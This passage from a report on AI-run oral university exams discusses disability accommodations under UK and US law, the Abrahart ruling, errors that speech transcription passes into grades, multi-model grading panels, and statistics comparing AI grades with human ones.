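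Wright and Ji report that the London School of Economics separates communication skills from understanding in oral exams. They warn that speaking ability can still be a hidden part of the mark when the criteria leave it out, because students have to speak to show what they know. Teachers who want to measure only understanding therefore have to look at the exam's format as well as its rubric.

### The Abrahart case

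English law makes a similar distinction, and the High Court applied it to oral assessment in *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024). Natasha Abrahart was a second-year physics student with depression and social anxiety disorder. A compulsory module assessed her laboratory work partly through interviews of up to 25 minutes and ended with a group presentation in a 329-seat lecture theatre. She answered no questions at her first interview. She missed the next three and received zero for each of those experiments. She took her own life in April 2018, on the day of the presentation.

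Her father sued the university. A county court found in 2022 that the university had unlawfully discriminated against her, and the High Court dismissed its appeal. Under the Equality Act 2010, a university does not have to adjust a *competence standard*, the level of ability that students must reach. But it must make reasonable adjustments to a *method of assessment*, the way it finds out whether they have reached that level.

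The university argued that explaining and defending one's work orally is a core competence of a professional scientist. The court looked at the course documents. One of the degree's 31 intended learning outcomes mentioned verbal presentation, and the documents did not assign it to this module. The marking scheme gave no marks for the quality of a student's speech. The interviews therefore tested knowledge and understanding, and nothing in the course documents ruled out conducting them by text.

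The judge recommended asking what ability the exam measures, what standards define the required level, and which parts of the process are only methods. His examples show how the answers can differ:

| Exam | What stays fixed | What the university may have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a car wheel | The criteria for a properly changed wheel | The format of the practical test, and the time allowed unless the test also measures speed |
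| Spoken French | The required level of fluency | The location, the number of people present, or whether the student gets the questions in advance |
| Bristol's laboratory interviews | Understanding of the experiment | Whether the student has to answer face to face and aloud |

Lawyers differ over how far the ruling goes. Hamer, in *The importance of reasonable adjustments*, says the court found that a method of assessment is "rarely, if ever" a competence standard. Hamer works for Britain's equality regulator, which intervened in the case. The judge was more cautious: he favoured a narrow exemption, but said he probably did not need to decide when a method and a standard become inseparable. He also accepted that another court could have disagreed about which adjustments were reasonable. Burin and Atrey (2024) still conclude that the ruling makes it harder for universities to defend an assessment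 method as a competence standard.

Instructors who want to grade speech should say so in the learning outcomes and marking criteria before the exam. They should also check that the skill they are grading requires speech. At NYU, for example, students earn the communication score by giving structured answers under follow-up questioning, which they could also do in a typed dialogue.

### The US duty

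US universities that receive federal funding have a similar duty under a regulation of the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights, 34 CFR 104.44. Their course exams must reflect what a disabled student has achieved, not the student's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, "except where such skills are the factors that the test purports to measure". Universities must also modify academic requirements that discriminate against disabled students, unless they can show that the requirements are essential, and provide aids such as interpreters where students need them.

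The rule covers manual skills, so replacing speech with typing does not guarantee compliance. A student whose hands tremble or tire quickly may lose as many marks in a typed exam as a student who stammers loses in a spoken one.

The needs below can overlap, and students with the same condition may want different things. Ipeirotis and Rizakos have not systematically studied disabled students, so much of the advice is based on how the software works rather than on trials.

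### Stammering

About 1% of adults stammer, according to Hurst. A stammer can cause a silent block, in which the student knows the next word but cannot start saying it. An AI examiner with a 15-second silence limit may interrupt the student during a block. Hurst points out that the usual adjustment, 25% more time, does nothing to resolve a block. It is better to switch off the silence limit and let the student press a button when the answer is finished.

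The rubric can also penalise students for stammering. Hurst reports that phrases such as "confident delivery" and "prompt and concise response" are common in marking schemes. A course should delete such phrases unless it is grading delivery, and tell the grading models to ignore repetitions and pauses. A grading model at NYU did not follow a similar instruction, so the software could also remove repeated syllables before grading and keep the original transcript for appeals.

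Hurst opposes simply excusing students from oral assessment, because excused students lose the chance to practise communicating and may feel that less is expected of them. He suggests a recorded presentation followed by written questions. This removes the live audience, but a student who answers the questions at home can ask a chatbot for help. A typed exam in a supervised room avoids that problem. Students who stammer and would rather speak should still be able to.

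### Deafness

A deaf student may be unable to follow a synthetic voice, and a voice-only examiner has no face to lip-read. Captions let the student read the questions, but the software may still transcribe the student's speech badly. A typed exam removes both barriers for many deaf students. It works less well for those whose first language is a sign language, since they have to read and write in a second language.

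Some of these students will need an interpreter. An AI examiner that accepts only speech or text cannot follow signing, so the interpreter has to voice the student's answers. The silence limit should be off because interpreting takes time. The interpreter should receive the course's technical terms beforehand. The transcript should leave out exchanges between the interpreter and the student, such as a request to repeat a sign, because they might make the student seem unsure. A human examiner may be the better choice, given how much there is to arrange.

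Speech may not be essential even in a language exam. The High Court gave the example of a test of face-to-face communication in French, where it might be reasonable to let a deaf student use sign language.

### Slow processing

Some students need longer to take in a question or put an answer together. In a spoken exam, they may forget the start of a question while they are still working out the end. Showing the question on screen until they finish answering fixes this. Extra time overall does not help if the examiner still interrupts every pause, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos call for adjustable pacing as well as longer time limits.

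Typed exams can disadvantage the same students, because reading and typing also take time. Sarne and colleagues extended Bar-Ilan's exam from 16 minutes to 19 for students entitled to extra time. That is 19% more, or about one extra minute per question. This may be enough for someone who types a little slowly, but a student who needs 50% more time would need 24 minutes. The software can easily set a different limit for each student, so a course has little reason to give them all the same extension.

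### Autism

Many autistic students find precise questions and a predictable format easier. "Can you tell me about your sample?" is a poor question if the rubric expects reasons, because a student may answer only what the examiner asked. "Why did you choose this sample?" makes the expectation clear. The Illinois rubric, which reserves full credit for details that students volunteer, could especially disadvantage students who answer literally. Clear wording helps other students too, so it should be the default.

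Students can't easily predict adaptive questions, but the course can make the rest of the exam familiar by publishing a sample transcript, saying how many questions there will be, and having the examiner announce each change of topic. Staff could also approve a second, plainer wording of each topic in advance, so that the examiner can explain a question without giving away the answer.

### Anxiety disorders

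An anxiety disorder can stop someone from taking part in an oral exam at all. Abrahart had coped with written exams, and staff noted that she was doing well on the course apart from the interviews. At the trial, a witness said getting the questions in advance would have helped her, but attending would still have been difficult. Both sides accepted that replacing the oral assessments with written work would have removed the disadvantage. Her father's lawyers proposed, as one form of written work, that she type answers live from another place, as she already did when messaging other students.

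An AI examiner could conduct that kind of exam, and might suit some anxious students better than a person would. A few NYU students with anxiety-related accommodations volunteered that they found the AI examiner less stressful than a typical exam. But most of their classmates found it more stressful than a written exam, so a university should not assign an AI examiner to every anxious student as an accommodation. It should ask each student, and offer a familiar human examiner or, if live questions are the problem, a written assignment. The procedures for a student in distress apply in every format.

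### Working in a second language

Speaking a second language is not a disability, so the duties described above do not cover it on their own. Taking an exam in a second language can still lower scores for reasons unrelated to what the exam is meant to measure. Before the NYU exam, several students in the first cohort worried that the software would not understand their accents. Afterwards, an international student described a different problem, "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English".

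Bar-Ilan let students choose between Hebrew, the language of instruction, and English. Sarne and colleagues wrote and maintained the examiner's instructions separately in each language instead of translating them during the exam. Of the 546 sittings, 43 were in English, but only 22 students took them, too few to show whether the two versions were equally hard.

Students could choose their language, but in one appeal, switching between Hebrew and English had garbled a student's answer. A typed exam should show the answer as the examiner will receive it, so that the student can correct it before submitting.

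Bar-Ilan's scoring rules probably also help second-language students, although they apply to everyone. On the five-point scale for understanding, a short, correct answer earns at least 3, and forgetting an exact name does not lower the score below 4. When an answer is ambiguous, the grader is instructed to favour the student.

A course cannot offer every language a model can use, because staff must be able to read the transcripts and decide appeals. If it offers only English, the examiner should at least use plain English. One question at NYU began "Tighten it up for me", an idiom that even a strong student may not know. If the course also teaches English, as it might for pharmacists who will advise patients, it can score English separately.

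### How a transcription error reaches the grade

In a spoken exam, speech-recognition software first turns the audio into text. The examiner bases its next question on that text, and the grading models score it. A mistranscribed word can therefore prompt a follow-up about something the student never said, and can also make the answer look wrong. Using several grading models does not help, because they all read the same transcript and can all make the same mistake. NYU's rule for sending exams to a person relies on disagreement between the models, so it could easily miss this kind of error.

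The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the student actually said. A low error rate does not guarantee a fair grade. Suppose a student says, "The treatment group was not randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect selection." If the software leaves out "not", it makes one error in 13 words, a rate of 8%, but reverses the student's point. If it leaves out both uses of "the" and changes "may" to "might", it makes three errors, a rate of 23%, but keeps the student's meaning.

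Error rates can also differ greatly between groups. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are long out of date, so the figures should not be applied to current products. But a university cannot assume that the gap has closed for its own students, whose accents and speech conditions may differ from those the developer tested.

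Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that language models may partly make up for such errors by using context. A model grading a statistics exam could read "rock curve" as "ROC curve", a standard graph of a classifier's performance. They did not measure how often this works. The risk is that a model that corrects the software's mistakes may also correct the student's. If the transcript has "precision" where the right answer is "recall", the grader cannot tell from the text whether the student or the software made the mistake.

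For the second cohort, NYU added a live transcript so that students could spot errors and rephrase. The share who agreed that voice interaction worked well rose from 57% to 69%, although other changes to the exam may explain some of the rise. Checking the transcript takes effort, and students whose speech the software transcribes badly have to do more of it. The exam clock should stop while students make corrections. A student could use a correction to improve the answer, so the software should keep the audio and both the original and corrected transcripts.

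Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend checking transcripts of accented speech against accurate ones. A course could do this before the exam by recording volunteers with different accents and speech conditions as they answer practice questions. A person would transcribe the recordings, and the grading models would score both the human and the automatic transcripts. The difference between the two scores shows how many marks speakers lose because of the software's errors, which matters more than the word error rate. The course would then need a statistical test to tell whether some groups lose more marks than others.

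### A typed alternative

Typing avoids transcription errors. Sarne and colleagues chose it partly because speech recognition can garble the names of functions and variables, and partly because students can organise and revise a typed explanation before sending it.

When Ipeirotis and Rizakos reported on NYU's exam after two cohorts, it still had no typed version, no adjustable time limits or pacing, no practice run and no choice of voice. They consider these accommodations necessary before wider use. Universities in England should check for them before buying an AI examiner, rather than wait for a student to ask, because the High Court described the duty to make adjustments as "anticipatory". This means that a university has to think in advance about the barriers that different disabilities create.

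A typed exam must measure the same thing as the spoken one. *Reasonable adjustments and the Equality Act 2010*, from the regulator of UK vets (RCVS), requires veterinary schools to show that a changed assessment remains valid and reliable. For an AI exam, this means using the same topics, help and rubric in both formats. Most people speak faster than they type, so typed answers will often be shorter, and the rubric must not reward length. Students who find typing difficult may need dictation, a person to type for them, or the spoken exam.

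The course could let only students with an approved accommodation type their answers, or it could let everyone. Restricting typing makes scores easier to compare, but students then have to request the accommodation, and some will not. Abrahart's condition kept her from seeking help from strangers. If the exam is not meant to assess speaking, offering everyone the choice is better. The main risk is that students will paste in answers from a chatbot, which is another reason to supervise the room.

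### How the examiner should handle accommodations

The software should apply approved accommodations before the first question. Bar-Ilan did this by matching students against a list supplied by the course, so nobody had to mention extra time at the exam. The list needs to hold only settings, such as "24 minutes, typed answers, no silence limit", because the examiner doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The examiner should not withdraw a setting because a student seems to be coping. The US government guidance *Testing accommodations* notes that people with a history of academic success may still be entitled to accommodations.

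Some students will ask for a change during the exam. The examiner should immediately grant any change that is open to everyone and refer the rest to staff:

| Student | What the examiner does |
|---|---|
| "Can I see the question in writing?" | Shows it |
| "Please speak more slowly." | Slows the voice and repeats the question word for word |
| "I'm dyslexic. Will you mark my spelling?" | Says that spelling does not affect the score, if that is the course's rule, and continues |
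| "I have a disability and need more time." | Stops the clock, saves the answers and contacts staff |

For the last request, the examiner could say, "I've paused the exam and saved your answers. A staff member will contact you about what you need." It should not ask what the disability is or whether the student has a doctor's letter. If nobody is available, the student should be able to reschedule on the same terms as someone who stops because of distress.

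A member of staff can then decide whether evidence is needed. The High Court accepted that universities will often have good reason to verify what a student tells them. But it held that what a disabled person says or does "is evidence", and that in urgent or severe cases this may be enough to require the university to act. The student does not have to know which adjustment to ask for. Staff at Bristol discussed options such as giving Abrahart written questions in advance, but waited for a formal support document while she kept receiving zeros. An AI exam system could easily repeat this mistake by recording a paused or missed exam as a fail, so it should record no grade until staff have dealt with the request.

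Staff also need to receive these messages promptly. According to Hamer, once one member of staff knows about a student's disability, the law treats the whole university as knowing. It is unclear how a court would treat a remark made only to an AI examiner, but a university that stores the transcript would be unwise to argue that it didn't know because nobody had read it.

Graders should not learn who received an accommodation. Corada's *How Should Testing Entities Report Test Scores for Test-Takers Receiving Disability-Related Accommodations?* sets out the US rule against "flagging", which means marking a score to show that the test was taken with an accommodation. The rule covers how testing organisations report scores, but knowing about an accommodation could also make a grader harsher or more lenient. Before grading, the software should remove the time limit, the length of pauses and any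 conversation about accommodations from the record graders see. It should keep the full record separately for appeals and for checking whether the exam is fair to disabled students.

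## Turning a transcript into a grade

Expecting an AI grader to be perfect would be unfair, because the alternative is human examiners, who often disagree on marks.

### How far human examiners disagree

Medical educators call strict examiners "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured this difference in the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians (MRCP). The exam had 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004. Two examiners marked each candidate on each of seven tasks, which gave 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners. Both members of a pair watched the same performance, so a consistent gap between their marks had to come from the examiners.

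The analysis extends the Rasch model described earlier, in which the chance of success depends on the candidate's ability *a* and the difficulty *d*. In simplified form, it adds the examiner's strictness *c*:

P(good mark) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + c − a))

If ability equals difficulty, the candidate has a 50% chance of a good mark from an average examiner (*c* = 0), but only a 27% chance from an examiner one unit stricter.

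According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, examiners' strictness accounted for 12% of the variability in the MRCP exam, and examiners varied more than the tasks did. This was enough to change about one pass-or-fail result in 25. A follow-up, *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, describes the overall effect on results as small, partly because each candidate met ten examiners, which diluted the effect of any one strict or lenient examiner, whereas a student in a university viva usually meets one or two. In a 2008 exam of communication skills, also cited in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, examiners' strictness explained 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability only 10%.

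A shared rubric does not necessarily solve this. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people graded introductory programming work with the same rubric. Their agreement was close to chance, and they were inconsistent even when they re-marked work they had already graded.

An AI grader applies one standard to the whole class, so a student's grade does not depend on which examiner they get. But if that standard is too strict or too lenient, every mark is wrong in the same direction, and there is no second examiner to reduce the error. The error matters most for students near the pass mark.

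### Three ways to score an exam

At NYU, three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) read the whole transcript. Each scores the student from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria: problem framing, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication. It must quote the transcript to support every score. In a second round, each model reads the scores, reasons and quotations from the other two, identified only as "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and can revise its own scores. Claude then acts as chair and gives the final grade out of 20.

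Bar-Ilan relies more on arithmetic. The grading program scores each answer from 1 to 5. An answer earns 5 if it explains what the code does and why, 3 if it explains only what the code does, and 1 if it contradicts the code. A fixed table converts the average score and the difficulty of the questions into a range of marks, and the program chooses a mark within that range. One student scored 3, 4 and 5, the last on a hard question. The average of 4 gave a range of 90 to 96, and the program chose 91.

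A separate program marks the code, and the final grade is three quarters oral score and one quarter code score. If that student's code had earned 82, the median for the exercise, the grade would have been 0.75 × 91 + 0.25 × 82 = 88.75, which rounds to 89. A student can follow this calculation and see where the marks came from.

However, the table can make an exam's mark jump when the exam is regraded. Sarne and colleagues ran the oral grader five more times on each of 50 stored exams. For 44 of them, the five marks were within 5 points of each other. For the other six, they differed by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point change in one answer's score could move the average into a different band. A formula without bands would avoid these jumps.

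At Northwestern, the software first learns the instructor's standard. It provisionally grades every answer in the class and picks out the 20 it graded with the least confidence, with no more than four from any student. The instructor scores these as examples. The software then grades 15 randomly chosen answers, and the instructor marks each score "agree" or "disagree". If the instructor disagrees with two or more, those answers are added to the examples and the check starts again. Otherwise, the software grades everyone.

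Using the instructor's own examples is a good idea, but 15 answers are too few to show that the software has learned from them. If the instructor would disagree with one score in five, the software would still pass the check about 17% of the time. At one in ten, it would pass 55% of the time. To rule out a disagreement rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, the instructor would have to check 46 answers and disagree with at most one. The instructor also sees the software's score before deciding whether to agree, which makes agreement more likely. It would be better for the instructor to score the answers first and then compare. Mikhelson reports no figures for how often instructors and the software agreed.

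If the instructor later overrides a score, the software uses the override as a new example and regrades the whole class. This stops an instructor from being generous to only one student, but it also spreads any mistake the instructor makes. Staff should see which other grades an override would change before they accept it.

### Measuring agreement

Two graders can give the same score most of the time and still disagree about every fail, so counting matching scores, the simplest way to compare graders, can be misleading. For example, if each grader passes nine of the same ten students but they fail different students, they agree on the other eight, or 80%.

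*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D₀ / Dₑ

*D₀* is the observed disagreement. *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when graders always agree, about 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse.

In the example, the graders disagree about two students in ten, so *D₀* is 0.2. They gave 18 passes and 2 fails between them, and two scores drawn at random from those 20 would differ 19% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.19, or about −0.06. If each grader had passed five students and the two had still agreed about eight, chance disagreement would have been 53% and alpha 0.62. For scores with more than two levels, as at NYU, a version of alpha gives large gaps between scores more weight than small ones.

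By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as good agreement. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report that the NYU models fell well short of this when they graded separately, and exceeded it after reading each other's work:

| | Autumn 2025, before | Autumn 2025, after | Spring 2026, before | Spring 2026, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores two or more points apart | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
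| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

### Why conferring inflates agreement

The rise in alpha does not show that the grades became more accurate. Agreement helps confirm a grade only if the graders reached their scores independently. Suppose three graders each make the wrong pass-or-fail decision 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote would be wrong only about 10% of the time. If two of them copied the third, all three would always agree, but they would still be wrong 20% of the time.

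NYU's first-round scores are the closest it has to independent ones. But the models all grade the same transcript, including any transcription errors, and they may have learned similar tendencies from similar training data.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos believe the models changed their scores because of evidence in each other's assessments, not just to reach a compromise. In one exam, a model lowered two of its scores after reading the other models' reasons but kept its 4 for risk and ethics, because the student had proposed an "escalation path to in-house lawyers" that another model had overlooked. They also point out that Gemini, the most lenient model, changed its scores the most.

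The example is encouraging, but the outlier would also move furthest if each model simply moved towards the average. In autumn 2025, the first-round averages were 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude, with an overall average of 14.3. If each model had moved two thirds of the way towards that average, Gemini would have dropped by 1.3 points, Claude would have risen by 0.9 and GPT-5 by 0.4. In fact, Gemini dropped by 1.3, Claude rose by 0.9 and GPT-5 rose by 0.3. These are class averages, so they do not rule out real persuasion in individual exams. A better test would be to give a model invented peer scores that are clearly too low, with plausible reasons, and see whether it follows them.

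After the second round, Gemini was still more lenient than Claude, by 1.1 points in the first cohort and 0.4 in the second. Removing Gemini would have raised alpha for the total score from 0.83 to 0.97 in the first cohort and from 0.95 to 0.99 in the second. But removing the member who disagrees can raise any panel's alpha, and Gemini might have been right. Ipeirotis and Rizakos keep it because a lenient grader forces the stricter ones to justify their deductions. This is a sensible reason, but nobody has tested whether keeping a lenient grader improves the grades.

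A course that uses a panel should therefore store the first-round scores and report how well they agreed. It can still let the models confer, since one may have missed something in a long transcript.

### Which exams a person should check

Ipeirotis and Rizakos flag an exam for human review in either of two situations:

- Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point out of 20.
- Gemini is more than two points from the midpoint between Claude and GPT-5.

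If Claude gives 13, GPT-5 gives 14 and Gemini gives 16, a person reviews the exam because Gemini's grade is 2.5 points from 13.5, the midpoint of the other two. If Gemini gives 15 instead, the gap is only 1.5 points and the exam isn't reviewed by a person.

In spring 2026 the rule flagged one exam out of 37, or about 3%. At that rate, a course of 1,000 students would have about 30 exams to review. This forecast is unreliable because a single flagged exam out of 37 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also based the rule on how the models behaved in these two cohorts, so it may flag more or fewer exams when the models change.

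More seriously, the rule only catches disagreement that remains after the models have had a chance to resolve it. A wrong but persuasive argument in the second round could end the disagreement, and the rule would then not send the exam to a person. Using the first-round scores would avoid this but create much more work, since Claude and GPT-5 started more than one point apart on 36% of exams in autumn 2025. As a compromise, staff could read as many exams as they have time for, starting with those where the first-round scores differ most.

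To catch mistakes that all the models share, staff should also read a random sample of exams on which the models agreed. If 5% of those grades were badly wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. Staff should read exams close to the pass mark too, because a small error there can change whether the student passes.

### Live grades are too generous

An examiner needs a running assessment of the student, at least to choose the next question. In the Illinois exam, the final grade also came from this assessment, which the hidden evaluator kept as a running record.

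After the semester, Challen and Zilles had a different model, Claude Fable 5, read each finished transcript and grade it by the same rules. On a four-level scale, only 35% of the 40 exams with a live grade got the same grade, and 80% were within one level. The live evaluator had given 20 students the top grade, while Claude Fable 5 gave it to two.

The difference could have come from the new model or from reading the whole transcript at once, so Challen and Zilles repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, the model behind the live grades. GPT-5.2 also matched the live grades only about a third of the time, but it gave the same grade as Claude for 65% of the exams and was within one level of Claude's grade for 39 of the 40, so the way of grading mattered more than the model.

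The live evaluator was apparently too lenient because it gave too much credit for answers that students reached with the help of detailed follow-up questions. The rubric reserves full credit for what students volunteer. The evaluator also guides the interviewer, so it is partly assessing the results of its own hints.

The stricter grades may not be the right ones. When Claude withheld the top grade, one reason it gave was that the grade is supposed to be rare, which does not depend on what the student said. For a human comparison, Challen and Zilles each re-marked the same ten transcripts without seeing the AI grades. They gave the same grade to six and were within one level on nine. On the tenth, one gave the top grade and the other the second lowest. They disagreed partly because one averaged the parts of the exam while the other went by the weakest part, as the rules required. Using one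 method for both halved their disagreement. On these ten transcripts, the live evaluator was at the lenient end of the range.

Ten transcripts are too few to measure agreement precisely, since six matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the episode still shows that a rubric has to specify how to combine the parts, whether the grader is a person or software.

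Challen and Zilles now plan to use live scores only to steer the conversation. They plan to take the official grade from a second reading of the whole transcript and have an instructor review the exam if the two scores differ. Other courses should do the same. Bar-Ilan already has a separate program re-score every answer after the exam. Northwestern also grades from the full transcript, but it keeps the software's count of hints from the live exam, so if that count is too low, the grade will still be too high.

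### Do the scores measure understanding?

A grader can be consistent and still wrong. When Sarne and colleagues re-ran Bar-Ilan's code reviewer on the same programs, its scores were almost identical each time, with a consistency of 0.999 out of 1. Yet on the third exercise it deducted points from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file the staff had supplied.

To check whether the oral score measures understanding, Sarne and colleagues compared it with other measures, using criteria they set before extracting the data. The oral score should not merely repeat the score for the code, and it should be related to how well students do elsewhere. On the third exercise, the correlation between the oral score and the quality of the same code was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.06). The correlation with students' average grade across their degree was 0.42 (0.29 to 0.52), and both results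 met the criteria.

The correlation with degree grades is good evidence that the exam measures something real. Neither random marks nor a grader that rewarded only tidy code would produce it. The correlation is also comparable to those for ordinary courses. Among 121 students with complete records, grades in three programming courses had correlations of 0.33 to 0.53 with the rest of the degree, and the correlation for the average of two oral exams fell within that range.

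But good students differ from weak ones in more than how well they understand their code. They may also write better, prepare more or stay calmer. Students who typed more words got higher oral scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44. Longer answers may show more understanding, or the grader may reward length itself. On the third exercise, adjusting for length lowered the correlation between oral scores and degree grades from 0.42 to 0.35, so length explains only part of that correlation. Sarne and colleagues did not adjust for writing quality.

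The lack of correlation with code quality is harder to interpret. Bar-Ilan allowed AI assistance, which weakens the link between understanding a program and writing a good one. The code scores had no clear relationship with degree grades either. Random error in the code scores probably doesn't fully explain this, because students who scored well on one exercise tended to score well on another (a correlation of 0.39). The result shows that the oral and code scores measure different things, but not that the oral score measures understanding.

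Combining the oral and code scores into one grade can hide a low oral score. A student with 50 in the oral and 95 for the code gets a final grade of 61, and so does a student with 61 in both. A course meant to certify understanding should report the oral score separately or require a minimum in it.

In NYU's first cohort, students averaged 1.94 out of 4 on experimentation, their weakest topic, and the instructors realised they had spent too little time on it. They gave it more time the following semester, and the average rose to 2.70. Scores on a valid exam should rise when teaching improves, so this is some evidence of validity. But these were different students, and the examiner was also asking clearer questions by then, so teaching may not explain the whole rise.

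The NYU instructor and teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams from the first cohort. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the evidence that the stricter models had quoted, the instructor accepted most of their deductions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that instructors tend to credit what they know a student understands, even if the student did not show it in the exam. That is plausible, but the instructor changed position after seeing the models' arguments, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement between models that have conferred. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the check informal.

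### Comparisons with medical examiners

Several studies in medical schools have directly compared AI and human graders. Together they suggest which parts of an answer AI grades well, though none tested a university viva conducted by AI.

AI graders do best when the answer key is clear. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with three doctors on 902 written answers to 12 questions from medical exams at Sorbonne University. Graders gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Agreement between pairs of doctors was 0.90 to 0.92 on weighted kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.88 to 0.90 against the doctors' majority decision, while GPT-4o reached only about 0.3. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the gap shows that accuracy depends on which model does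 the grading. The best models did worst on most of the questions where the doctors disagreed most, which suggests that unclear questions or criteria were part of the problem.

The same pattern appears in simulated consultations. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini agreed closely with a human rater, and with each other, on whether the doctor had obtained particular facts from the patient (kappa 0.84 to 0.89). They agreed less about diagnostic reasoning, treatment plans and advice, which are closer to what a viva is meant to test. The study used only one human rater, so it is unclear whether two people would have agreed any better.

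*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an oral exam. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 92 students each spent up to 15 minutes interviewing an AI patient aloud. An AI scored each student, and so did one of ten faculty members, who did not see the AI's score. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement between the AI and faculty was 0.51 overall, 0.54 for gathering information and only 0.29 for communication. Their scores differed by about 3 points out of 100 on average.

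A three-point difference was enough to change a student's rank considerably because nearly everyone scored about 93. Such a narrow range also lowers measured agreement, and a statistical correction for it raised the overall figure to about 0.72. The faculty were also an imperfect standard, since they had no formal calibration and differed in strictness. Those differences accounted for 37% of the variation in their total scores that the AI's score and the patient case did not explain. Gao and colleagues conclude that the AI was relatively generous to weaker students, but the opposite seems true from their figures, since the AI's lowest score was 77 and the faculty's was 84. They consider the method suitable for practice and feedback but not for deciding on its own whether a student passes.

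A study of surgical oral exams looks more favourable to AI than it is. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) had six AI models and three senior surgeons grade answers to three simulated cases. They measured how consistently each group ranked the candidates with *Cronbach's alpha*, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. The AI graders scored 0.70 and the surgeons −0.92, which means the surgeons tended to rank the candidates in opposite orders.

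The candidates, however, were the same six AI models, not trainee surgeons. They performed similarly, which makes any ranking unstable. With only three surgeons grading, a negative value can also arise by chance. The surgeons had the rubric but no training in applying it. Cronbach's alpha also rises with the number of graders, and there were twice as many AI graders as surgeons. For three AI graders, it would be about 0.53. The figures for agreement on pass or fail are best ignored because they are inconsistent. The study reports that pairs of graders agreed 56% of the time, but by its own definition only 14 of the 162 scores were fails, so pairs must have agreed at least 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues do not claim that AI graders are better than trained human examiners.

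### The missing comparison

No university deployment has compared its AI grades with those of trained human examiners who marked the same exams blind. Ipeirotis and Rizakos name this as a next step, as do Sarne and colleagues.

For such a study, a course would draw exams from the whole range of scores, including fails. At least two examiners would practise on other transcripts until they applied the rubric in the same way. They would then mark each exam separately, with access to the recording and any submitted work but not to the AI's score or feedback. Two examiners are needed because the AI's agreement with one person means little without knowing how often two people agree. An AI grader that matches trained examiners' grades 65% of the time may be good enough if the examiners match each other 70% of the time, but not if they match each other 95% of the time.

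Course staff should decide how far the AI's grades may differ from the examiners' before anyone starts marking, and they should check agreement on fails and borderline passes separately. When most students pass comfortably, overall agreement can be high even if the AI and the examiners disagree about nearly all the others. The sample must also be large enough to compare groups of students, since average agreement can hide a bias against one group.

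This would test the grading but not the questioning. A human examiner reading a transcript can mark only the answers the AI's questions drew out, and better questions might have drawn out more. Testing the whole exam would require some students to take two vivas on the same work, one with a trained human examiner and one with the AI, in random order. Some would also need to take two vivas with different human examiners, to show how much scores change even when both examiners are human.

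## Testing whether scores are fair across groups

Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they cannot claim that the NYU exam is fair to every student, because they have not checked whether its scores are equally accurate across groups. Testing companies have used computers to score essays and recorded speech for more than 20 years, and their researchers have studied whether the scores favour particular groups. Most of those tests use fixed questions, so the researchers' methods can be used to check how an AI examiner grades but not how it questions.

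### The limits that testing companies use

The best-known guidelines are associated with the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the US organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) calls for five kinds of evidence. The scoring method should suit the test's purpose, agree with human markers, relate sensibly to independent measures, and work across different tasks and versions of the test. Developers should also examine its consequences for subgroups.

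The framework's numerical limits are widely used:

| What to check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and human scores (correlation or weighted kappa) | At least 0.70 |
| How far that agreement falls below the agreement between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised gap between the machine and human averages, all students | Less than 0.15 |
| The same gap within any one group | No more than 0.10 |

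A standardised gap is measured in standard deviations, so if a class's marks have a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 0.10 is one mark.

These are rules of thumb. According to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), the 0.70 limit rests on the idea that the machine then accounts for about half the variation in scores (0.7² = 0.49). The paper also describes a test question on which the machine's scores passed easily, with agreement of 0.86 and a gap of 0.01, but reduced the error in predicting students' *true scores* (the average that many human raters would give) by only 25%.

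### Three meanings of "fair"

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, separate three questions that a single gap can blur together. Let *S* be the machine's score for a student, *H* the human score, and *g* the student's group:

- **Accuracy by group:** E(g) = average of (S − H)² in group *g*
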